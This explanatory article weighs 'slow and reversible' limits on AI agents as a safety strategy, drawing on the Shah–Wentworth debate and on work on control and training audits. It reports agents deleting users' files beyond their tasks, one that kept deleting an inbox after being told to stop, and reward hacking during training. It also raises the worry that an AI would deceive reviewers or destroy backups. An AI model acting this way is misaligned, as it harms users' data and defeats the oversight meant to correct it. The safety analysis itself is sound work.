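# Slow and Reversible AI as a Safety Strategy: How Much Risk It Removes and What It Costs

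## What slow and reversible AI means

Slow and reversible AI is a proposed safety strategy in which an AI system takes only actions that people have time to check and are able to undo. It applies mainly to agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to run code, move files, send messages and spend money. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sketched the idea in 2020 in an online exchange with fellow researcher John Wentworth. They disagreed about how much it would help, and people still do.

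Suppose a small architecture firm asks an agent to tidy its shared drive. An unrestricted agent picks out files that look old or duplicated, then writes and runs a short script that moves or deletes thousands of them within a minute. Without being asked, it also emails a few clients to say their download links have changed. If one of the "duplicates" was the only signed copy of a contract, the firm may not find out for months.

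Under the two limits, the agent first lists what it would move and delete. It doesn't act on the list until an employee has read it and struck out whatever looks wrong. The agent moves files marked for deletion to a holding folder for ninety days, and the drive keeps a record of where everything used to be. The agent drafts the emails to clients, and a person sends them.

The firm is invented, but the work is ordinary. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, advertises desktop tidying as a use for its agent Cowork and suggests that users supply rules for what to keep, archive or delete. The bad outcome has also happened in practice. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was repairing software for analysing stock-options data in 2026. While rebuilding a test environment, it mistook junctions, which are Windows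 pointers to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders. It followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. It also deleted the project's file history, which could not be recovered. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to a production server that had reportedly wiped a finished season.

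### Time to check, and a way back

In the exchange, Wentworth used "slow" to mean that a human has time to double-check, that is, to examine an AI's proposed action or finished work before it takes effect. An agent that composes a plan in half a second still counts as slow if the plan then waits for someone to read it. The agent in the stock-options case deleted more than 400 files a second, which is too fast for anyone to supervise file by file.

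Having time to check an action does not guarantee that the check will catch an error. If the agent had paused and proposed clearing out a test folder, the proposal might well have looked harmless, because the agent was wrong about what the folder contained.

A limit also has to hold even if the AI ignores instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. In the firm's case, the software that carries out the agent's commands would have to hold every deletion until an employee approved it, whatever the agent did.

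An action is reversible if someone with the means and authority to do so can restore the state that came before it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into graded classes of reversibility and sets three requirements for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. The agent must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A public message that people have read fails the third requirement, because they still know what it said after its author deletes it.

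The system usually has to save the record before it acts, since the action may destroy the information needed to undo it. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on how several agents can share one system, builds this into each tool. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves a copy of the contents, which a separate script can restore. The paper offers no such script for a few operations, such as sending external mail and executing a payment, because none could exist.

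Those two examples also show how an action can meet one limit and fail the other. A manager can spend an hour reading an email before the agent sends it, but the email can't be taken back once it is sent. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had an agent renumbering pages when it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Nobody caught the deletion beforehand, but it could be undone because Dropbox, the file-storage service, still had the files.

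An incident in February 2026 tested both limits. *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records an allegation by the investor Nick Davidov that Claude Cowork deleted about 15 years of family photos while organising his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete what it had labelled temporary Office files, and Davidov agreed. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* reports that the agent's script then removed a folder it had wrongly treated as empty. The photos were not in the computer's trash. Davidov recovered them only because Apple's support staff told him about an iCloud feature that restores an earlier backup. The permission check had failed to protect the photos, and their recovery was lucky because he hadn't known the feature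 existed. A deliberate version of the strategy would have someone confirm that the files could be restored before the agent changed anything.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea grew out of an argument about why AI is hard to control. In *Alignment as Translation*, Wentworth (2020) supposed that computing power and data, which keep getting cheaper, became free. Software could then model the physical world almost perfectly, down to the molecules, and answer any question put in those terms. People would still need a way to specify what they wanted. A model at that level would not need the concept of a cat. It could track the air vibrations when someone says the word and the cells that make up the animal, but nothing would connect the two.

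The translation problem is the difficulty of turning what people want into terms an AI can act on without losing the meaning. Wentworth thought it was the central problem of alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend. He considered several approaches. Programmers can translate by hand, but this is laborious and error-prone. They can give the machine examples, but it may generalise from them in ways no human would choose. They can reward it for getting things right, but then somebody has to specify what "right" means, which is the original problem again.

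The remaining option is to have the AI do the translating, which Wentworth saw as a chicken-and-egg problem. He compared it to teaching English to a Korean speaker who doesn't know that a lesson is under way. Pointing at trees and saying "tree" achieves little. Once the pupil understands "please learn this language", examples can teach the rest, but someone has to convey that first request in Korean, and if they get it wrong, everything that follows will be wrong too.

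For most requests, the problem is probably smaller than it was in 2020 because agents now take orders in plain English, but some of it remains. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of how the company screens its coding agent's actions, includes a case adapted from its internal incident log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a body of code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

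In the comments under Wentworth's post, Shah said that mistranslation alone would not convince him that AI was a grave risk, because people would turn off a machine that misunderstood an order and started doing something strange. Wentworth replied that an AI could be dangerous in the way a nuclear weapon is. Even without pursuing any goal, it could make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to intervene, for instance by designing and printing a virus.

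Shah agreed with the description and argued that if the danger comes from fast, irreversible changes, engineers should look for ways to give the AI an undo button and make it act slowly. He compared this to the mechanisms that he assumed let operators turn off a nuclear power plant. He granted that these safeguards need translating too, since someone has to specify for the machine what "undo" covers, but he found it plausible that this would be easier than translating everything people might ever want.

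Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly digest, in April 2020 that an undo button or off switch would be his preferred approach if bad translation were the main source of AI risk, but he doubted that it was. An AI that chooses its actions to bring about some outcome might stop people from pressing the button. His proposal therefore addresses misunderstood instructions, and it would be unfair to judge it as a plan for containing an AI that works against its users.

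His later work keeps to that division. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written at Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate mistakes, where an AI causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They think mistakes can be handled mostly with ordinary safety engineering, including testing, staged deployment and mechanisms that verify an action is safe. They leave severe harm from mistakes outside the paper's scope and consider it much less likely than severe harm from misalignment. For sufficiently powerful systems, they would have AI help human overseers.

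### Mistakes, overreach and aims of its own

The two limits are easier to judge if we divide the harms further into honest mistakes, overreach, and harms from an AI that pursues its own aims.

In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about the situation. The photo folder was not empty, and the junctions led somewhere important. Overreach is action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, and it can happen even when the agent has every fact right. Anthropic's examples are an agent that uses a credential it happened to find or deletes something in its way. Overreach can also occur without changing anything. In an experiment Yan ran, participants supervised a simulated agent whose unrequested actions included reading financial data and personal messages.

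An AI with aims of its own is a different case, because the harm serves a purpose that its users do not share. When Anthropic described its screening system, it wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests each model for it before release. It also lists the danger of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. The hostile aims are then the attacker's, not the AI's, and the 2020 exchange did not discuss them.

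These categories overlap. Deleting the branches could count as a mistake about what the user meant or as exceeding what the user had authorised, and Anthropic treats it as the latter. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, overreach could be a mistake or misalignment, depending on whether the system knew that its developer would not have wanted the action.

The division is still useful because the reviewer's task differs for each kind of harm. To catch an honest mistake, the reviewer needs a fact that the agent lacks, such as what is in the folder. To catch overreach, the reviewer has to compare the action with the request, which is easier for whoever made the request. If the AI has aims of its own, the reviewer may be relying on information that the AI has manipulated. Some harms are also easier to undo than others. A backup can restore a deleted file whatever the reason for the deletion,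 but it can't help once someone has read a private message, and an AI with its own aims might try to destroy the backup first.

### The price of the limits

It takes time and money to check an AI's changes and keep them reversible. If the architecture firm's agent proposes 600 changes and an employee spends ten seconds on each, the review takes an hour and forty minutes. The firm pays for that time and for the extra storage, waits longer for its drive to be tidied, and still has to send its own emails. This burden is usually called an alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer AI compared with a less safe one.

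Competitiveness is related to the tax and sometimes confused with it. It is how well a checked AI compares with rivals' unchecked AI in cost, speed and range of work. The tax can stay the same while competitiveness changes. If every architecture firm had to review its agent's deletions, each would still lose the hour and forty minutes, but none would fall behind the others.

The alternative to checking an AI's actions indefinitely is fuller alignment, which means making an AI that reliably does what people mean and so needs less checking. In Wentworth's terms, that requires solving the translation problem itself. Fuller alignment would also take research and cause delay, and nobody knows how much of either. Shah argues that if slow and reversible operation is easier to achieve than fuller alignment and removes most of the trouble, it is probably the best thing to work on next.

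Whether he is right depends on how much of the risk the limits remove and what they cost, on which there are four main views. Shah thinks the limits would eliminate about 95% of the problems at a cost developers could bear. Wentworth replied that most of the danger, and most of the economic value, lies in the long tail of failures that are each rare but together matter a great deal. A third view is that the case Shah set aside is decisive, because a capable AI with aims of its own would deceive its reviewers and disable the undo mechanism. The fourth is that competition would erode the limits, because a company that loosened them could work faster and more cheaply than one that kept them.

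## The case that these limits remove most of the risk at a bearable cost

In the comments under *Alignment as Translation*, Shah agreed with Wentworth that making an AI slow and reversible is a patch that leaves the underlying problem unsolved. Shah thought an AI asked to cure cancer might still misunderstand so badly that it started working on a plan to kill everyone, but that the two limits would let people stop it before it carried out the plan.

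Shah estimated that the limits would eliminate about 95% of the problems. If he is right, and if the limits are also easier to build than fuller alignment, the next year of effort should go into the limits, even if fuller alignment would be better in the end. The limits would make the AI less competitive, but he thought the loss was modest and would shrink.

Shah gave the 95% in a comment as a rough figure, not a measurement. He didn't define it, and wrote first of 95% of the problems and later of 95% of the risk, which can differ widely. For example, limits that stop 95 of the 100 mistakes an agent makes in a year remove 95% of the problems, but much less of the risk if one of the remaining five would bankrupt the firm.

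Shah's case for working on the limits first would still hold if they removed 80% of the risk instead of 95%, but not if they stopped many small harms and few large ones. He accepted several of Wentworth's reasons for expecting some failures to get past the limits, including that reviewers might not understand a plan well enough to reject it and that any simple definition of "reversible" would miss some complicated cases. He seems to have counted these failures among the remaining 5%.

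### A path of growing trust

Shah argued that the loss would shrink because people would not have to check everything forever. They would start the AI on simple tasks whose results they could check quickly. Once they believed they had fixed its faults on those tasks, they would let it do them faster or without oversight, and then move on to harder ones.

At the architecture firm, an employee might begin by reading all 600 of the agent's proposed changes. If she finds no errors, she might read one in ten the next time, which takes ten minutes, and spend the hour and a half she saves on supervising a harder job. If the 600 changes contained no errors, and she would have noticed any, the firm can be 99% confident that the agent gets fewer than about one in 130 similar changes wrong. That is enough assurance for renaming drawings but not nearly enough for deleting signed contracts, so the firm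 should continue to read every deletion, and keep the holding folder, long after it stops reading the new file names.

Self-driving cars developed in a similar way, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the technology further. This took more than two decades, a long delay, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Software agents may get through the stages faster, because some of their mistakes, such as misfiling a drawing, can be undone, unlike a car crash.

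A good record at one stage may also mislead people about the next. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The test data included those prescriptions, but in a hospital that needed a prediction, doctors wouldn't have prescribed the antibiotics yet.

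In the most ambitious part of Shah's path, early AI systems help build better ones. If the first system had 95% of the risk removed, people could use it to design a second that understood them better and might have 99% removed, and so on until almost no ongoing risk was left. Similarly, he argued that the first agent would be slow but its successors would be faster, so most of the economic loss would fall in the first few phases.

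Wentworth objected that an AI with a slightly wrong idea of what people want may also have a slightly wrong idea of what "help us fix this" means. Shah agreed and said nobody should expect the method to work the first time, but people could keep trying because they could unplug the system and start over whenever everything went wrong. Each attempt would also show them whether the AI had done what they wanted.

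This means the limits matter even when the AI's help turns out to be bad, because they let people try again. Shah noticed that, as a consequence, people could never ask for something completely new without a human there to check that the AI had understood. That seemed wrong to him, though he couldn't say why. He also admitted that he had only an intuition, and no good arguments, that the improvements would not stall partway.

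### Reviewing finished work

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a similar case in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025) by comparing AI agents to employees. He pointed out that people hired to do a job may pursue their own goals at the employer's expense, and that employers have developed many ways to supervise them. Lee thinks many of these methods will work on AI agents too, and that some will work better on agents than on people.

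Approving each step went badly for Lee. Claude Code asked for his permission before it ran commands that might do harm, but he often didn't understand what a command was for. He soon found the requests annoying, so he gave the agent blanket permission for many common commands.

Lee had more faith in another safeguard, which limited the agent to the files in its working folder. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access a task requires. The principle is hard to apply strictly to people, because they do many different jobs in a week and nobody can predict everything they will need. With AI, a company can start a separate copy of the agent for each task and put it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that holds only what that task requires. When Lee wrote, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules already ran each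 copy on its own virtual machine in the cloud.

Nobody needs to watch an agent closely inside a sandbox like that. The user waits until it has finished and looks at the result. If she doesn't like it, she deletes that copy of the agent and tries again with different instructions. If the result is code that a company wants to use, it then goes through the checks that programmers designed to catch each other's mistakes:

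- A version control system records every change, so the team can quickly go back to an earlier version.
- Automated tests check whether the new code does what the organisation requires.
- An experienced developer reads the change and can reject it or ask for revisions.
- The company releases the code in stages, perhaps to employees first or to 1% of users.

Lee prefers this arrangement because a finished piece of work is easier to judge than a string of commands. The reviewer can compare it with what she asked for, and she makes one decision, whereas approving each step might require dozens. The agent also works at full speed until its work is about to take effect. A person still has time to check the work, but the delay is much shorter than if the agent had to stop at every command.

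The sandbox does have to be fully isolated, though. If the agent in the stock-options case had been working on a separate machine that held only copies, it would have had no live files to delete. That agent also destroyed the version control record, so version control is a dependable way to undo an agent's changes only if the agent can't do the same.

Lee finds the same sequence of proposal, review and execution in fields outside software. Architects and engineers draw up detailed plans before a company builds a factory, and medical researchers submit a study to a review board before starting it. He expects AI to write more of the proposals and help people evaluate them, while the people responsible keep demanding documents they can understand.

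The delay from review often matters little because the work itself is slow. Even if an AI could design a perfect factory in five minutes, construction would still take months or years, and a week or even a month of review would barely change the opening date. Review can also improve the design, however capable the AI is. A chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise she left an important goal out of her instructions, or a contractor may know something the AI was never told.

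This argument is strongest for factories and weaker for tasks that take only seconds, such as answering customers or placing trades, where review could take up most of the total time. Lee grants that organisations will differ on how much review is worthwhile. A video game startup might skip formal review, while a large hospital system might spend months on it. He doubts that competition would force high-stakes industries to abandon review. He also says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence or in an AI that rapidly makes itself more powerful than humanity, so his confidence applies to agents that people can still manage more or less as they manage each other.

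### Keeping control without solving alignment first

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject requiring human approval for every action. They argue that in most settings this sacrifices so much of the benefit of automation that either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them properly or a less safe competitor wins. They regard it as one extreme, and the other as relying on alignment and leaving safety decisions to the AI while it is running. They think discussions of AI control focus too much on these extremes and neglect the many methods in between.

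Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend comes from older kinds of engineering. A company can audit a system before release and at intervals afterwards. It can monitor the system in use, so that a person steps in only when the system departs from its expected behaviour. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it automatically when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Regulators brought in circuit breakers for trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Lee, favour least privilege, and they also want designers to ensure that any action that changes something can be undone.

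They keep Shah's undo button but replace most of the waiting for approval with alarms and automatic stops. This should cost much less than having a person read everything, but it gives up some protection, because an alarm can miss a harmful action that looks normal by the measure the company chose.

Their answer to the fear that an AI will disastrously misread an order is much like Shah's. They imagine someone telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and people would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations expect a system to prove itself on less important work before they trust it with consequential decisions, so they would find this kind of fault early.

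The example works because the robot's failures are visible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI might behave well in tests but cause harm once it has more power. They treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to help developers detect it.

They stated their position more boldly that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that control without alignment was possible, required no scientific breakthroughs and did not even seem "particularly hard". They want many of the limits on an AI's power to lie outside the system, where it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, an agent that rewrites its own code still can't empty a company's account if the bank requires confirmation from a director. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI became able to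 build better versions of itself (recursive self-improvement).

Their position on policy has changed little. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they still favored resilience over heavy restrictions on AI companies. Resilience is the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. The essay is mostly about people who misuse AI, and its proposals include helping schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do.

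### Rewinding a model's training

Developers can use the same reasoning while they are still making an AI. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, suggested concentrating on ways to catch and correct a misaligned model. He thought AI that could automate much of AI research might be only a couple of years away, and that nobody would understand alignment well enough by then to be sure of getting it right the first time.

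Developers would start with a model already trained on a large body of data and train it further to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points they would audit it with many methods at once, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke it into bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, such as a badly designed reward or a batch of poorly labelled examples. They would go back to an earlier stage of training, change the procedure and try again. Once the model passed, they would release it gradually and keep monitoring it. If they found a serious warning sign after release, they would go back to looking for the cause.

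In this scheme, audits check the model for problems, and developers can return to an earlier version if they need to. Restoring that version doesn't undo what a released model has already done, so the scheme depends heavily on how much the audits catch before release. Anthropic had already done this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions showed reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning the model found ways to score well without properly doing the work. Changes to the training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

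Bowman's proposal rests on two hypotheses, and he says he isn't certain of either. The first is that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts, and the second is that a model that no longer shows any is very likely to be aligned. The second becomes less safe to assume with each attempt, because developers who keep trying until a model passes may eventually select one that passes without being aligned.

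An invented example shows why Bowman wants half a dozen or so different methods of detecting dangerous models. Suppose each method misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, and the methods fail independently. Two methods would both miss it 9% of the time, so if ten attempts in a row produced a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would pass is about 61%. With six methods, that chance falls to about 0.7%. This calculation is too optimistic if the methods share a blind spot. Bowman would therefore have researchers who know all the safeguards build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past them. He would count their failure as only indirect evidence of safety, since a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

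Unlike Shah's limits, this process is meant to produce an aligned model, so it could also lead to fuller alignment. Bowman warns that it could still be enormously slow and expensive. He expects it to become unreliable for systems that reason much better than people do, and hopes that by then earlier systems will be able to do much of the safety research. Shah similarly hopes that an imperfect AI could help design a better one.

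### Separating fast AI from inventive AI

Some jobs need an AI that acts faster than anyone can check. Another commenter under Wentworth's post proposed a way to allow this, reasoning that the danger comes from an AI that is both fast and unpredictable. The commenter argued that people will want both speed and creative thinking from AI, but that one AI doesn't have to supply both.

The commenter's model was a large business or an army. The top level does the slow, abstract, inventive thinking, the middle level turns strategy into concrete tactics, and the bottom level carries out its instructions quickly. The upper levels learn of individual decisions at the bottom only afterwards and can't interrupt them, so they control the bottom level by sending it a revised policy. People would check the AI's work when instructions pass from one level to the next. The instructions would have to be readable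 by people, but checking them would add little delay because policies change slowly anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar for the few real-world jobs they think require superhuman speed. Their example is controlling a nuclear reactor, where narrow automated tools handle the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

Wentworth replied that people can know exactly what rules a system will follow and still fail to foresee the results. He could understand every line of a program, for example, and still find its overall behaviour surprising. A person who checks the instructions for the fast layer therefore has to predict their consequences, and Wentworth thought this brought back the translation problem.

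His objection applies even to instructions in plain English. Suppose the architecture firm's planning agent proposes a rule to delete any file that nobody has opened for five years if a newer file has the same name. An employee finds the rule sensible and approves it. A fast script then follows it exactly and deletes the signed copy of a contract, because someone later saved an unsigned draft under the same name in another folder. If the script sends its deletions to the holding folder, the firm has ninety days to notice the mistake.

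The commenter pointed out that people already deal with fast systems that behave in surprising ways, such as high-frequency trading systems, which can shut down automatically if the market moves too much. Wentworth answered that such safeguards work only when people know in advance what kind of failure to expect, or when they survive the first one and learn from it. He thought they might not survive the first big mistake with a powerful and poorly understood AI.

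## The case that the rare remaining failures hold most of the danger and the value

Wentworth accepted that limiting an AI to slow and reversible actions would make it somewhat less dangerous, but he doubted this would help much. In the comments under *Alignment as Translation*, he guessed that removing 95% of an AI's problems would deliver less than 10% of its economic value, and perhaps less than 1%. He thought it would also remove only a small part of the risk, because he expected most of the value and most of the risk to lie in the long tail of rare failures.

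### Work that still needs a person

One of Wentworth's examples is a car that drives itself safely on 99 trips out of 100 but needs a human to prevent an accident on the other one. Nobody knows which trip that will be, so someone has to sit behind the wheel and watch the road every time. The car is still useful, as cruise control and automatic braking are, but it doesn't give commuters their time back. Wentworth put that time at about an hour every weekday for each worker in the United States, and guessed that the 99% car was worth less than a tenth as much as one that needed no driver.

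He had run into the same problem at a mortgage start-up that wanted to approve loans automatically. The team expected to automate at least 90% of the approval conditions, weighted by how often they came up, and this proved feasible. But most applications had some complication, such as alimony income, an unfinished roof repair or an ex-spouse on the title, even though no single complication was common. As an invented example, if 20 possible complications each affect 5% of loans independently, about 64% of loans will have at least one. Applications with a complication needed an employee to review them, so the company couldn't offer the instant decisions it had hoped to sell.

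A business can get around this if one person can oversee many automated jobs and handle the exceptions. Wentworth argued that this often fails because the person may not be able to react in time, as when a car is about to crash or a customer expects an immediate answer, or because they may need too much context. The requirements for a mortgage depend on one another, so an employee who has to settle one of them may need to understand the whole application, which is most of the work.

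Neither obstacle is serious for the architecture firm with the untidy drive. The deletions can wait until the afternoon, and an employee can judge most files by their names and dates. If the agent sorted 95% of the files correctly and flagged the rest, it would save her most of the work. It would save much less if she had to read a project's correspondence to find out whether a drawing was out of date. Wentworth's figure of less than 10% therefore fits some jobs much better than others. He based it mostly on his experience of trying to automate things, and Shah shared the intuition that most of the value is usually in the tail of rare cases.

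### Harm without hostile aims

Wentworth separated what makes AI dangerous, which is extreme capability, from what makes it hard to align, which is the translation problem. His argument about danger applies even to an AI with no goals. A nuclear missile silo has no goals, but he pointed out that nobody would want a confusing interface on one.

He suggested that an AI without goals might be able to print a virus or set off all the world's nuclear weapons at once. He expected disaster if such a system were as hard to understand as the AI of 2020 and surprised its users as often. A surprising action would be enough, even if it wasn't clever, as long as it was also large, fast and irreversible.

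The two limits would rule out this kind of action if they worked perfectly. Wentworth's claim is about the failures that get past them. If those failures are deadly, too rare to show up in testing, and likely to happen eventually, then stopping all the others hardly reduces the risk.

One might expect smaller accidents to give people a warning first. *Alignment as Translation* has a list of reasons why they might not:

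- The AI is usually so useful that people ignore the risk.
- Developers patch each error and leave its cause alone.
- A mistranslated instruction may be more likely to go catastrophically wrong than slightly wrong.
- Errors are rare, or don't look like errors in the technical detail that testers can see, and checking the real-world results is expensive.

Wentworth added that the absence of hostile aims could make problems harder to find. An AI pushing hard towards some goal tends to exploit gaps in its instructions, so testers may see the gaps early, whereas an AI with no such drive might not reach one until it received an unusual request.

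### The share of problems and the share of harm

Shah's 95% figure could be right and most of the danger could still remain. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI can fail in 100 ways, each with an expected harm equal to its probability times the damage it would do. If 95 of these have an expected harm of 1 each and the other five have 1,000 each, the total is 5,095. If the limits eliminate the first 95 completely, 5,000 remains, which is about 98% of the harm.

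The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,000. If the five remaining types were no worse than the others, only 5% of the harm would be left. Half would be left if each of the five carried 19 times the expected harm of an ordinary failure. Neither Shah nor Wentworth had measurements that could show which case is closer to the truth.

Double-checking might stop the worst failures more reliably than the minor ones, because a plan to kill everyone, like the one in Shah's cancer example, would probably alarm anyone who read it. But Wentworth was thinking of failures that look fine to the reviewer. He blamed the illusion of transparency, people's tendency to believe they have made themselves clearer than they have. Under that illusion, an instruction seems to work 95% of the time, until its author discovers that the AI had understood something else all along.

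### Fixing faults as they appear

Wentworth wrote *What's Hard About Long Tails?* (2020) largely because of this exchange. It seemed to him that Shah accepted that the risk might lie in the tail but also believed that people could remove most of that risk by fixing problems as they came up. Wentworth thought these two beliefs contradicted each other.

Wentworth's first illustration is a fire insurance company that earns $2.5 million a month. In most months it pays out little, but about once a year it faces $5 million in claims, and about once a decade $25 million. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent fires of that sort. Within a few decades it has prevented 95% of fires, yet he says its expected profit is still negative infinity. The problem was always the rare, enormous fires, which the company has done nothing about. It may even be worse off, because it no longer has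 the smaller fires as a warning.

The example frequencies don't imply an infinite expected loss. A $5 million claim once a year costs $5 million a year on average, while a $25 million claim once a decade costs $2.5 million a year. If that pattern continues, each rarer class of fire adds less to the average than the one before it, and the total is finite. The expected loss would be infinite only if fires that are ten times rarer were roughly ten times as costly, or more. A reader raised a separate objection, that the company can't lose more than the total value of the buildings it insures.

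Wentworth agreed that real losses are usually bounded. He said long-tail problems mostly come from many unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences, which do harm because they are frequent in total. He made an exception for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, where a single event can matter more than everything else.

Wentworth's second illustration fits this version of the argument better. It imagines a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new kind of problem. Wentworth counted 100 to the sixth power, or a trillion, possible places for problems. If the order of the six doesn't matter and none repeats, the number is about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix one at a time. A reader replied that failures aren't likely just because many are possible, and that real cars fail in simpler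 ways, such as by mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth said that engineers still dealing with faults like that had hardly started on the long tail of rare failures.

Rare failures are slow to eliminate when they come from many different faults. Suppose an agent has 10,000 possible faults, and each one spoils one job in a million. Together they spoil about 1% of jobs. After 1,000 jobs, the developers will have seen about ten failures, almost certainly all different. If they fix all ten faults perfectly, the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.999%. They would need about 700,000 jobs to halve it, even if they fixed every fault as it appeared.

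That is hopeless for the architecture firm, but it may be quite manageable for a large AI company whose agent does a million jobs a day, because the obstacle is the number of trials. The company can learn this way only if it survives the failures, so it has to find any fault that would destroy it before that fault occurs even once.

### Knight Capital

When a reader asked how trading software copes with rare failures, Wentworth pointed to Knight Capital, a firm that had handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software malfunctioned for 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) set out how several small oversights had combined to cause the failure.

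Knight stopped using one function in its order-routing software in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the part that counted how many shares the function had already bought or sold, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the on-off setting that had once activated the old function, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders with that setting reached the missed server and started the old function, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and so kept trading.

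While handling 212 customer orders, the software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold a further $3.15 billion of shares short, which it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the fault. Within a year it had merged with another firm.

Wentworth instead remembered the cause as a testing tool that someone had accidentally connected to the real market. That is closer to an earlier accident at Knight, in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider more broadly whether it could stop mistaken orders from its other systems. The SEC criticised the firm for changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from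 recurring", which is much the same as Wentworth's complaint about fixing faults as they appear.

The rest of the order supports Shah's view more. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the loss. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and no automatic stop when the firm's total exposure passed a set amount. It could have built either one without foreseeing this particular fault. The combination of errors was rare, but fairly ordinary safeguards would have caught it or limited the damage.

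Those safeguards would have had to work without much help from Knight's staff. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, the earliest about an hour and a half ahead, and nobody acted on them. Once trading had begun, staff tried to undo the change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This restored the earlier code, which contained the fault, so the old function was activated on those servers too and the problem got worse.

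### Whether growing trust converges

In Shah's sequence, where each AI helps people build a safer one, the step from 95% to 99% would cut the remaining risk fivefold, from 5% to 1%. Two more fivefold cuts would leave 0.04%.

Wentworth thought this overestimated how useful the first system would be. If most of the value is in the tail, an AI with 95% of its problems removed provides perhaps 10% of the value of a perfect one, and might only help its makers remove 96%. The resulting system might provide 15% of the value and help them reach 96.5%. If each improvement continued to be half the size of the last, the total would never pass 97%. Wentworth thought progress was more likely than not to stall like this. He still considered the method worth trying, but he wouldn't rely on it without a dependable way to tell whether it was working.

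Both sequences are guesses, but Wentworth argued that progress should slow because an imperfect AI doesn't supply any new ground truth, meaning independent evidence of what people actually want. If someone has only enough data to estimate a quantity to within 5%, clever processing of the same data won't improve the estimate. Similarly, averaging a thousand readings from a thermometer that reads two degrees high still gives an answer two degrees too high.

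He compared Shah's plan to using a 95% accurate dictionary to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help with translation. The request itself might come out wrong. "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" is very close to "What should I say if I want to convey this?", and someone relying on the dictionary couldn't tell which he had asked. An AI might give much the same answers to both questions for a long time before the difference caused a disaster.

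Shah replies that people can keep trying and restart the system whenever it goes wrong. This answers the thermometer objection, because the result of a real task is a new measurement.

Wentworth replied that it would measure the wrong cases. The dangerous instructions are those that nearly always produce the expected result, so people would see very few of the failures they most needed to learn from. The AI would then have to draw the right general lesson from a handful of examples, and people would also have to translate "the right general lesson" for it. He also noted that developers often train an AI through millions or billions of rounds of trial and reward. If those haven't taught it what people mean, a few more under human supervision probably won't either, although he allowed that the supervised rounds might be of higher quality.

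Restarting an AI also can't undo what it has already done, so Shah's method helps much less with a failure that has got past both limits.

### Reliability thresholds and the driverless car

Shah had claimed that testing and reversibility would be enough if alignment were mainly a matter of translation. In the comments under *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, he found the argument against this claim "somewhat persuasive".

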